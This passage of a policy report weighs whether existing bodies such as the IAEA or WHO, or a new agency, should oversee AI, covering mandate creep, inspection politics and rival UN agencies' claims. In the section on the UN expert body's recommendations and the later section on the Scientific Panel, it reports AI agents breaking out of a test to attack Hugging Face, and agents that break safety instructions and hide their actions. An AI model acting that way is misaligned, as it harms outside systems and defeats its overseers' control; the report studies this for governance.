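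A new body can also start quickly if it does not wait for every state to join. Seventy-five states signed IRENA's statute at its founding conference in January 2009, and the statute took effect in July 2010. The United States and China were not among them, though both joined later. An AI body could start the same way, but if those two countries again joined late, it would have no authority over the most important AI companies for several years. Both are already members of the IAEA, which is the best argument for using it on grounds of membership, political standing and legitimacy.

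States' quiet acceptance of an existing body's growth is weak evidence that they would accept its authority over AI. Such growth often goes through because no parliament has to vote on it and no delegation minds enough to object. A state that stays silent about the CTBTO's tsunami data service has hardly endorsed the organisation, and it would probably object if inspectors came to its data centres. Since 2021 China has objected to the IAEA secretariat's talks with Australia about safeguards for the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia plans to acquire with American and British help, arguing that the matter goes beyond the secretariat's mandate and belongs to all interested members. Since China contests the mandate even over nuclear fuel, it would surely contest one over AI chips.

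### A vote for everyone

For poorer countries, the main attraction of an existing body is its wide membership. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven international governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. These countries will live with AI systems and rules made by others. At WHO or the IAEA's General Conference, each would have the same vote as the United States.

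IAEA members each have a vote, but they do not have equal influence. The Board makes most decisions on safeguards, and 13 of its seats are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, which is the wrong expertise for AI. Singapore, which has many data centres but no nuclear power plant, would have to be elected to the Board. Members could change the criteria only by amending the Statute.

The IAEA's reliance on voluntary contributions, which made up 34.7 per cent of its revenue in 2025, further weakens the power of its members' votes. The G77, the main group of developing countries, warns that relying too heavily on these contributions could harm the agency's effectiveness and independence (G77, 2026). G77 members might see AI work, like nuclear security work after 2001, as another project that rich countries wanted and could pay for.

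Giving every country an equal vote can make a decision seem fair to Kenya but suspect to the United States. Wasil and colleagues find that security agreements usually try to balance these concerns by giving extra weight to countries with advanced capabilities while reserving seats for each region. Another option is to require separate majorities. The fund that helps developing countries phase out ozone-depleting chemicals has a committee with seven seats for developed countries and seven for developing ones, and a vote passes only with a majority in both groups. An AI body could similarly require a majority of all members and a majority of those that host large amounts of compute. The founders of a new body could write that rule at the start, but members of the IAEA or WHO would have to give up existing voting rights to adopt it.

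The broad membership of the existing bodies brings old disputes with it. The IAEA's Board splits over Iran, and WHO's Assembly debates health in the Palestinian territories every year. Some of these tensions would affect AI work in any forum, because governments that distrust each other over Ukraine or Taiwan will also distrust each other over chips. A new body would start with no backlog of resolutions, and its members could not delay AI work to gain leverage in a dispute about uranium. But it would have to persuade each country to join, which the existing bodies did long ago.

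### Companies without a seat

Only states can be members of the three bodies, but companies own most of what an AI inspectorate would want to see. Belfield thinks oversight of frontier AI could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. He also says their supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export control list, while one to three companies control each of many steps in making AI chips. Having so few companies makes them easy to find, but it also gives each one great bargaining power.

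IAEA safeguards reach companies through governments. The agency concludes an agreement with the state, and the state passes laws that require plant operators to keep records and admit inspectors. If an operator refuses, the state is in breach of the agreement. This works because governments license every nuclear plant and can close it. Few governments have comparable control over AI developers. Before the United States could promise an international body access to a private AI laboratory, Congress would probably have to give an American agency the power to order that access.

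An AI company's government would speak for it abroad, but their interests may diverge. A government may want to hide a weakness that the company would rather report, or may defend a company whose products it fears. Developers could ask for a seat of their own, for which there are weaker and stronger precedents. WHO lets some international business associations speak but not vote at its meetings, and refuses to work with tobacco and arms companies. The Global Fund gives companies a vote on its board, alongside governments, charities and affected communities. The International Labour Organization goes furthest. Since 1919, each country has sent two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, each with their own vote.

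An AI body modelled on the International Labour Organization would need a counterpart to the companies, but users, authors and people whose jobs are at risk have no single organisation to represent them. If five developers had votes and the public had none, the body would lose support in the countries that already feel excluded. Giving companies a seat without a vote would be safer. Chemical manufacturers had no vote in the negotiations on the chemical weapons ban, but they advised governments, took part in trial inspections and later helped persuade the US Senate to approve the treaty.

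Companies can also cooperate with a body that their government has rejected. An American developer could still test its chatbot against a WHO benchmark, because the test would not require WHO staff to enter its premises. But it could not admit foreign inspectors to a data centre if the US government forbade them on security grounds.

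## Mandate creep

China has complained that the IAEA secretariat exceeded its mandate in dealing with Australia's submarines. A government can make that complaint about almost any new work, and members would certainly make it about work on AI, so it helps to know when the complaint is true.

Mandate creep is the growth of a body's work into tasks that its members either did not clearly agree to or will not fund. Growth that members request and fund is not creep, however large. Ordinary interpretation is not creep either, because staff are finding a new way to do an agreed task and members can see them do it.

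| Case | Did members clearly agree? | Do they pay for it? | Creep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | Yes, by treaty | Yes, mainly through the regular budget | No |
| Environmental samples at declared nuclear facilities, from 1995 | The Board took note; existing agreements already allowed it | Yes, as part of safeguards | No, interpretation |
| CTBTO data for tsunami warning | Yes, after a trial | Forwarding the data costs little | No |
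| IAEA nuclear security work since 2002 | Yes, the Board approved the plans | Largely through voluntary gifts | On money only |
| WHO's 1993 question about nuclear weapons | A majority did, over objections | It cost little | Yes |

A task can be worth doing even if it is mandate creep, as with the nuclear security work. It can also stop being creep if members later adopt it and fund it properly.

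### Officials who see a gap

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, doubt that the common theory of agency expansion, in which officials seek bigger budgets and more territory, explains much. They point out that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed their organisations' expansion. Their article builds a theory from other researchers' case studies, mostly of UN agencies and the World Bank. They conclude that international officials have power of their own, drawn from their expertise and from people's respect for impersonal rules, and that professional beliefs shape how they use it.

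Those beliefs can enlarge a task even when nobody is greedy. Barnett and Finnemore give the example of international police training programmes. A professional police force needs courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so a training course grows into a reform of the whole legal system. An AI inspectorate could grow similarly. Its staff would count chips, realise that the count did not show what the chips had computed, and ask for power records and then for code. Each request would be reasonable, even though the members might have agreed only to the count.

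In *Displacement, Development, and Climate Change* (2016), the political scientist Nina Hall studied how the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) came to work on climate change without a mandate to do so. She found that officials often decided whether to enter the new field and then lobbied states to endorse the decision.

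The IOM is the clearest case of creep among them. Hall (2023), in *How IOM Reshaped Its Obligations on Climate-Related Migration*, used Council records and interviews with staff and donors from 2009 to 2013 to reconstruct what happened:

1. In 2006 the IOM asked members to pay for a small expert meeting on environmental migration. They did not, and an official recalled developed countries saying that the subject was outside the mandate.
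2. Staff turned to the UN Population Fund, which helped them to hold a seminar in Bangkok in February 2007.
3. Later that year the Council gave the subject three hours of discussion. Only Greece offered money, and it paid for a conference in 2008.
4. In November 2008 members complained of "mandate creep" and urged the IOM to keep to 12 agreed activities. The Director General replied that there should be none, and listed climate change among the emerging fields that the organisation should enter.
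5. In 2009 some members called the subject especially important, and in 2011 it was the theme of the IOM's main policy forum.

The work could begin without the members' approval and continue unless they stopped it, and most did not watch the Council closely. Donors tie more than 90 per cent of the IOM's income to particular projects, so staff could carry on with any project they found a sponsor for. One government's representative visited an IOM tree-planting project in Haiti that the government did not fund. The representative recognised it as mission creep but thought that somebody had to plant the trees.

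Heads of agencies can also shrink a mandate. *Moving beyond Mandates* (Hall, 2024) traces the UNDP's climate work through board decisions, speeches and more than fifty interviews. James Gustave Speth, an environmentalist who led the UNDP from 1993, persuaded members to put sustainability at the centre of its mission. Mark Malloch-Brown, who took over in 1999, cut the environmental staff and concentrated on poverty and governance. His successor, Kemal Derviş, said little about climate change at first but made it a main theme of his 2007 speech to the board, and in 2008 the board endorsed climate adaptation as part of the UNDP's work. Hall found no evidence that states had initiated these changes, although she had no records of their private meetings with the UNDP.

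Agencies differ in how readily they expand. Hall (2015) found in *Money or Mandate* that organisations with a legal duty to supervise a body of international law stay close to their core mandate. States also watch them more closely. When the UNHCR sought a role in protecting people displaced by climate change, its members blocked it, though they let the IOM enter the field. The IAEA's safeguards department resembles the UNHCR in this respect, and its lawyers were cautious in the 1990s. If AI work crept into the IAEA, it would probably come through training and advice, which members watch less closely.

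### Members and crises

Members also add tasks themselves, and the World Bank is the usual example. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the bank, described how its work expanded in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The bank began by lending for railways, ports and power plants. Each disappointing result showed that economic growth also depended on something else, such as sound economic policy, schools or honest government, and the bank began lending for that too. Governments also called on it in emergencies, including the Asian financial crisis, the rebuilding of the Balkans and the AIDS epidemic in Africa.

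The bank could add these tasks without appearing to leave its field because it treated each one as a means to economic growth. It promoted girls' education in Pakistan, for example, by citing the economic returns. An agency would be using the same reasoning if it claimed authority over AI because AI might help someone build a bomb or a virus. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar claim from WHO in 1996, but most expansions never reach a court.

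Einhorn doubted that the bank could easily drop tasks, because every programme had supporters who would resist. She complained that the bank had embraced "an unachievable vision" of conquering poverty instead of an operational mission, according to a press article reposted by Global Policy Forum. Five years later she called on members to disband the bank's main lending arm, according to IDEAs, a network of development economists.

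Other critics also blame the member governments. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) attributed the World Bank's proliferating goals partly to a lack of agreement about its basic mission. *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites changing shareholder priorities and weak accountability, and calls mission creep endemic to all international institutions. That last claim goes too far, given what Malloch-Brown did at the UNDP.

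Einhorn's essay is the judgement of an experienced insider, and she did not measure whether the bank's new tasks made it worse at the old ones. She also reports a bank study that found substantial success in economic reform programmes in 42 countries during the 1980s. Lending for reform had been added to the bank's original job, so some of the expansion of its role that she regretted had worked.

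### The argument against extension

Opponents of giving AI to an existing body can accept that the body would do the work competently. Their objection is that the damage to its present work would outweigh the gain, and it rests on three claims:

1. New work draws money and leadership from the core task.
2. Quarrels over AI spread to cooperation that still functions.
3. A body that acts beyond its competence loses trust in what it does well.

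The UNDP's history partly supports the first claim. When Malloch-Brown arrived, the programme was in financial crisis and had specialists in farming, education, public health, forestry and cities, all fields that other UN agencies covered. He thought it had spread its expertise too thin. But the environmental projects that survived his cuts took almost nothing from the core budget because the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid for them, so an outside fund can protect a host organisation's money.

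It cannot protect the time of the host agency's leaders. The IAEA has one Director General, who already deals with Iran, Zaporizhzhia and late payments. A consignment of chips missing from a great power's data centre would be at least as delicate as these, and he could hardly delegate it.

The second claim is correct about governments, but it is less clearly an argument against using an existing body. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine even though no single agency handled both subjects, so a separate AI body would not prevent this kind of retaliation either. Keeping AI out of the IAEA would protect nuclear inspections only from pressure applied through the IAEA itself, such as a fight over its budget or leadership.

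A dispute over one issue does not always spread to an organisation's other work. Most CTBTO signatories refused to turn the decision on tsunami data into a dispute about American ratification. But the data cost little and threatened nobody. An AI inspection could embarrass a government or expose a company's secrets, so members would have much more reason to bargain over it.

Barnett and Finnemore offer some support for the third claim. They argue that an international body's authority depends on appearing neutral and expert, and that officials often apply knowledge from one setting to others where it does not fit. The UN moved staff from its peacekeeping mission in Cambodia to Bosnia, where their habit of avoiding force worked badly. The International Monetary Fund gave Asian governments in the late 1990s roughly the same remedy it had given Latin America, and later admitted that this had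 made matters worse.

They also describe organisations that fit their goals to the procedures they already know. An AI department staffed by former nuclear inspectors might keep counting chips because it was good at that, even after developers had learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

It is less certain that such mistakes would damage trust in the host's older work. The World Bank has survived many failures, and Barnett and Finnemore note that members often leave failing organisations alone. The Court turned away WHO's question about nuclear weapons as outside the agency's competence, but nine years later WHO's members unanimously adopted the 2005 health regulations. Still, the IAEA has more to lose than either, because its findings matter only if governments believe them over the accused state's denials, and any government under investigation over uranium would cite the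 agency's mistakes about chips.

### What could contain the growth

Supporters of extension usually answer by proposing institutional safeguards, of which separate budgets are the most familiar. Hall's cases show their benefits and drawbacks. After the UNDP's board dropped the environment as a core priority in 2000, outside money spared the core budget but also let staff continue the work. An evaluation later criticised the UNDP for going after available money. For a separate fund to contain AI work, members would need to bar staff from accepting any contribution until the governing body had approved its purpose.

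Under **optional membership**, only states that joined an AI agreement would have to accept its duties and pay for it. The IAEA already serves conventions that many of its members have not joined. Optional membership deals well with the complaint that members never consented, but it does little about leadership or reputation, since the Director General would answer for the AI work in every member state, including those that stayed out.

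A **separate department** for AI could hire its own specialists and keep its own records, and people might be less likely to blame the nuclear inspectors for its errors. Departments staffed by different professions also tend to disagree. At the UNHCR, according to Barnett and Finnemore, the lawyers who protect refugees' rights have clashed with regional offices that were more willing to send refugees home when this suited a peace agreement or member states. The more the IAEA separated its AI staff from its inspectors, the less the AI staff would learn from the inspectors' experience, which is the main reason for choosing the IAEA.

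A clause that ends the task after a set time addresses Einhorn's point about programmes that nobody can close, but only if the task stops by default and members must vote to renew it. A planned review is not enough, since one did not end the IAEA's voluntary funding of nuclear security.

Time limits suit advice and training better than inspection, because a state that disliked the inspectors could wait for the deadline and obstruct renewal. Russia and China ended the Iran sanctions panel by veto. An AI inspection clause would therefore need renewal by majority vote, with several years between votes.

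### An AI department during a nuclear dispute

Suppose the IAEA's members have amended its Statute and the agency has an AI department to count chips in states that have joined an optional scheme. The United States and China have both joined. In the month when the Board is due to vote on a resolution against Iran, which Washington sponsors and Beijing opposes, the AI department finds that 10,000 chips are unaccounted for at a Chinese data centre. Only parts of this scenario can be compared with real events.

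Vote trading, the obvious danger, would be hard to do on a lopsided question. If abstentions do not count, ten of the 23 states that voted for the September 2026 resolution on Iran would have had to change sides to leave it without a majority (13 to 13). Beijing could more easily bargain for a delay. It might offer to let inspectors back into the data centre if Washington put off the Iran vote until the next meeting, and neither government would have to admit that the two were connected.

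Financial pressure would be even less obvious. If China paid its dues later than it already does, the agency could not prove that chips were the reason.

The most worrying precedent concerns access. Iran stopped applying the voluntary Additional Protocol after the IAEA Board reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006. If Iran had joined the AI scheme, it could likewise stop visits to its data centres, and China could do the same in sympathy or in anger. A nuclear dispute would then disrupt AI inspections, because states can most easily withdraw from voluntary commitments.

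The Director General might give way without anyone asking. He would be wording the report on the missing chips in the same week that he needed Beijing's help, or at least its silence, to get inspectors into Iran. He might soften the wording, or hold the report until the department also had a criticism of an American company to report. Barnett and Finnemore describe how hard UN officials work to avoid looking like the tool of any great power, and an official could mistake this kind of balancing for neutrality.

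A firm Director General would instead risk being removed. Hall mentions that the United States ousted the head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, when he insisted that his inspectors should be able to examine the United States as thoroughly as other countries. The case shows that a great power can remove the head of an inspectorate, though it does not show pressure over one subject spreading to another, because the dispute fell within his existing mandate. A Director General responsible for two subjects would give governments more reasons to attempt a removal.

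Some of this pressure could be blocked in advance:

- The AI department would send its findings to all participants on fixed dates and in a fixed format, without the Director General's approval. The CTBTO treats its data in a similar way.
- A committee of the scheme's members would vote on AI questions, so the Board could not delay them.
- Participants would pay several years' costs in advance, so a late payment could not stop the inspections.
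- The department would keep its own list of inspectors and its own confidential files, so a dispute over one set of staff would give no formal ground for refusing the other.

The measures would remove the easiest ways of linking the two subjects, but diplomats could still link them because the same foreign ministries would deal with both. The measures would also leave the department with its own voting members, money, inspectors and authority to report, sharing little with the IAEA except a building, a payroll and a legal identity. Governments could get much the same result by founding a separate AI body and having the IAEA's Board sign a cooperation agreement with it under Article XVI.

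## Rival claims to AI within the United Nations

Several UN organisations already work on AI, so a separate AI body would share the subject with them. The main ones are the ITU, UNESCO, the digital technology office in the UN Secretariat, the human rights office and a group of disarmament bodies. The IAEA would face the same competition if its members gave it AI work.

### Five partial claims

| Body | Source of its claim | What it does on AI |
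|---|---|---|
| ITU | Its founding treaty, on telecommunications; a 2022 resolution of its members on AI | Writes technical standards; has run the AI for Good summit since 2017 |
| UNESCO | Its founding treaty, on education, science and culture; its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics | Helps governments assess how ready they are for AI and what a particular system might do to people |
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | General Assembly decisions, including the Global Digital Compact of 2024 | Advises the Secretary-General and helps run the UN's new AI forums |
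| Human rights office | The 1993 Assembly resolution that created the post of High Commissioner | Reports on privacy, surveillance and other effects on rights |
| Disarmament bodies | The 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons; Assembly resolutions | Host talks on autonomous weapons and military AI |

The ITU has taken the widest view of its field. Its standards deal mainly with networks and equipment, and are voluntary unless a national law refers to them. But *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) also covers the safety commitments that sixteen AI developers signed in Seoul in May 2024, which have little to do with telecommunications. The ITU's reports do not bind its members, so it can publish them without much risk of complaints about mandate creep.

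The best-known text is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the first widely adopted global standard on the subject. They work for a campaign group on AI policy and are generally enthusiastic about the UN's role. The recommendation does not bind states, but UNESCO's constitution obliges members to put such texts before their national authorities and report on what they have done. The United States will no longer have these duties once it leaves UNESCO, which it is due to do on 31 December 2026.

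The UN human rights office has been the most willing to tell governments to stop certain uses of AI. In 2021, under Michelle Bachelet, it called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems until safeguards were in place, though it cannot enforce either.

These bodies compete over principles, standards, training and meetings. None of them tests frontier models or inspects data centres, and no UN organisation has claimed these tasks, the ones for which people usually invoke the IAEA.

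### The working group

The heads of the UN's agencies, funds and programmes meet in a Chief Executives Board, which the Secretary-General chairs. In 2020 the board's programme committee set up an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by the ITU and UNESCO. The group drafted ten principles for the UN's own use of AI, which the board endorsed in 2022. In 2024 it produced a white paper on what existing UN institutions and rules could contribute to AI governance.

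The group can share information and agree on common wording, but it cannot tell an agency to drop a project. The ITU and UNESCO each have their own treaty, assembly and budget, and the Secretary-General has no authority over their programmes. The two organisations are also in charge of preventing overlap, which is awkward because they are the most likely to overlap.

In January 2026 President Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN bodies, according to VietNamNet's *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế* ("UN makes plans for the risk of an empty chair"). The Chief Executives Board was on the list. Its members are agency heads, not governments, so the order did not remove an American seat, but it showed that Washington put little value on coordination among UN agencies.

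### An agency, but not yet

According to Nabil, supporters of a global AI agency in 2023 included UN Secretary-General António Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. That October, Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

The experts considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one at that stage. Their reasons were these:

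- Nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of processes and materials, many of them under state control. AI is a loose term for technologies with a vast range of uses, and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities.
- An agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce would become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. The experts did not think that governments had reached that point.
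- Lighter arrangements could start sooner and would give governments a shared view of the risks, which they would need before they could agree on what an agency should enforce.

They also described what might change the answer, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, or that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. They warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear.

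That warning is the weak point in their recommendation, because an agency takes years to build and a government that accepts the trigger should want preparations to start well before it is reached. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, said a real system had met three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. This comes close to the first of the experts' warning signs, although OpenAI contained the agents. The UN's leadership responded by proposing a framework and did not revive the idea of an agency.

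The experts recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a training network, a fund, a data framework and a small office in the Secretariat. Governments have acted on several of these, though the fund is still a proposal. The office opened under its present name in January 2025, and the training network has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

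### The Scientific Panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Gill called them "building blocks of a new architecture" (UN News, 2025). The Panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It reviews existing research and has no right to demand a company's records.

When the General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its competence, although the Assembly has the broadest remit in the UN system and was only choosing people to write reports. An agency whose founding treaty is about atomic energy could expect a much stronger objection of the same kind.

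The Panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026. Guterres later summarised its message as "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. In September the Panel issued its first short brief on a single subject, the Hugging Face attack. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the brief found the people running the test had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, and doubted that such practices would be enough as agents became harder to monitor.

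A second brief in November covered countries' ability to test AI systems in their own languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

The speed of the September brief is the best evidence so far that a new UN body can do useful work on AI. It came out about ten weeks after the attack, while governments took eight years to adopt the convention on nuclear safety. The comparison favors the Panel, since governments did not have to approve the brief. The Panel's remit also excludes military AI, so it cannot assess the systems that may worry governments most.

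### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its purpose is to share good practice, make national rules more compatible and exchange information about serious AI incidents. In 2025, UN News expected it to become the world's main venue on AI. The ITU's report that year gave a central place to the AI summits that governments have held outside the UN since 2023.

The meeting's organisation reflects a compromise between the claimants. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening, lists the UN's technology envoy and the heads of the ITU and UNESCO as leaders of a joint secretariat. The Assembly scheduled the first session alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second will take place at UN headquarters in New York in May 2027. Sharing the job and moving the venue spares governments from choosing one body to lead, but it leaves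 the secretariat answering to three leaders.

Guterres said that 111 of the countries participating in the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules, however, and none of the initiatives he announced there, such as pledges on child safety and environmental transparency, obliges a developer to do anything it has not agreed to do.

### Bridgetown

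On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. There, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to develop it within a year. The UN's news service, in a report carried by allAfrica, gave a more cautious version, in which governments should "begin discussions".

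The framework would contain six things:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for countries that cannot carry out the rest alone.

The fifth comes closest to the work of an inspectorate, but it is unclear who would do it. Three days earlier, Gill had lowered expectations in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), saying that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated text and kept military uses off the agenda.

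A year is a short time to negotiate even a non-binding text. UNESCO's members took two years, from November 2019 to November 2021, to commission and adopt their ethics recommendation, with an organisation already in charge of the drafting. Governments could move faster if they started from existing documents. There is some momentum. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised AI, up from three in 2017, and support for the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control of Frontier AI Models had grown to 32 states and the European Commission by the week of the summit.

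Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the proposal that would put most pressure on developers. She agreed that governments should be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly wanted to make market access depend on accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 leaders of states and governments and 11 heads of AI companies had signed. Governments can set conditions of sale without an international agency or an amended statute. Barbados alone is too small a customer to impose them on a large developer, but a group of countries buying together might manage it.

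Participants from poorer countries mostly asked for capacity. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited. The summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. If governments pursue that idea, it could provide the incentive that an AI inspectorate currently lacks.

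### Choosing the next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and by early December he had no successor. He said in Bridgetown that he would advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* ("Humanity must keep control over its own world").

Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on* (2026) records that governments had nominated eleven candidates, of whom three withdrew, including Bachelet, whose office had called for the AI moratorium. Olara Otunnu, a former Ugandan ambassador to the UN, made the most far-reaching institutional proposal. He told the Russian news agency TASS in September that he would work for a special body to oversee the UN's AI work, and that this body might also create frameworks for safety and governance. Such a body would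 address the rivalry within the UN more directly than the dangers of frontier models, since it would first supervise the UN's own programmes.

The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, which needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the results of the tenth straw poll, on 30 November:

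| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those who discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 |

None of the four could have won on these figures. Diplomats were speculating that a senior official might serve as caretaker if the Council had not decided by the end of the year.

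The delay matters for AI because a caretaker Secretary-General would have little standing to press governments for a framework, and the year Guterres asked for has already begun. But even a strong Secretary-General could not create an inspectorate, because a body with inspection rights would need a treaty. Guterres appointed advisers on his own authority in 2023, but the Panel and the Dialogue needed the Assembly's approval.

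### Mandates under review

These rival claims come as the UN is shrinking. In March 2025 Guterres began UN80, a reform programme that includes a review of the mandates governments have given the organisation over eight decades. The Secretariat counted more than 3,600 that apply to it alone, most with no end or review date. For 2026 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion and cut nearly a fifth of the posts funded from that budget.

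A review like this could help sort out the rival claims to AI if governments used it to decide which organisation does what, but there are reasons to doubt that they will. The review mainly covers the Secretariat, while the ITU, UNESCO and WHO answer to their own assemblies. AI mandates are also recent and popular, so governments are unlikely to give them up first. Officials whose older programmes are in danger also have an incentive to describe them as AI work.

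UN80 also shows that a new specialised agency could eventually be seen as duplicating other bodies. In September 2025 Guterres proposed closing UNAIDS, the thirty-year-old joint programme on AIDS, and moving its work to other UN bodies by the end of 2026.

The largest powers may want a narrower UN. VietNamNet reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Russia and China jointly promised to reform the organisation so that it could respond better to global challenges and keep to its basic mission of peace and security. A strict reading of that mission would favour talks on military AI over UNESCO's ethics programme, but the three governments have not said this, and they agree on very little about AI.

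### Why agencies compete

The simplest reason for agencies to claim a role in AI is money. Donors who have lost interest in an agency's regular programme may still pay for an AI project, and outside funding requires no increase in dues. Relevance also matters, because the head of an organisation without an AI programme can expect to be asked whether it has kept up.

Member governments drive much of the competition. Telecommunications ministries send delegates to the ITU, education and culture ministries to UNESCO, health ministries to WHO, and foreign ministries to UN headquarters in New York. Each ministry has more influence in its own forum and prefers that work go there. A government can therefore support rival projects in several forums without any of its delegates noticing a contradiction.

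The UN's training network, the ITU, UNESCO and WHO all offer governments help with AI policy, so some of their work overlaps. A small country may have the same two or three officials dealing with all of them. In its *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), the UN described international cooperation on AI as "fragmented and siloed".

Rival forums also allow governments to choose the one with the weakest requirements. In 2019 Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Two years later the UN human rights office asked governments to suspend its use in public places until they could show that it complied with human rights law. A government that wanted to install facial recognition cameras could follow the ITU standard, ignore the human rights office's request, and still say that it was working with the UN.

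The talks on autonomous weapons are a longer-running case. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes talks in both Geneva and New York. In Geneva, a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has led the work since 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. In New York, the General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote and, unlike in Geneva, every UN member has a mission. Ninety-six states attended the Assembly's consultations in May 2025, where they also discussed police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups, subjects the Geneva talks mostly leave out.

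States that want no new rules benefit from staying in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and they can block negotiations. In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention said they were ready to move towards negotiations, while others argued that existing law was enough. Yet most states, including many that want new rules, still preferred Geneva for the time being, probably because of what happened with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases, governments left the slow forum and concluded strict treaties outside the UN, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Their absence would matter even more for frontier AI.

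The disorder has some advantages. Had governments assigned AI to one agency in 2021, they would probably have chosen UNESCO, whose recommendation predates the public release of ChatGPT. Since then, WHO has written detailed guidance on large models in health care and the Scientific Panel has tested quick briefs on single incidents, without either having to wait for the other. Governments can learn from such trials only if somebody compares the results. The inter-agency group is the obvious candidate, but its two leaders would be judging their own work.

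### Where the IAEA, the CTBTO and WHO stand

WHO has the most secure place of the three because the other agencies do not seriously dispute its role in health, but it has not asked for a role beyond that.

The IAEA plays a minor part in the contest. It held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025, and technology companies that want reactors to power their data centres find it a useful contact. Grossi doubts that global AI governance is feasible, although as Secretary-General he would have inherited the digital office and the proposed framework. Eight Council members opposed him, so he looked more likely to stay at the IAEA. The CTBTO uses machine learning on its own data but has no visible part in the contest.

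None of the three appears to have sought a general AI role, and none belongs to the secretariat of the Global Dialogue. If their members offered them such a role, they would face serious competition from the ITU in writing safety standards and from the Scientific Panel in assessing risks. No UN body is competing to inspect data centres, since an agency gains little by claiming work that its largest members would not let it do.
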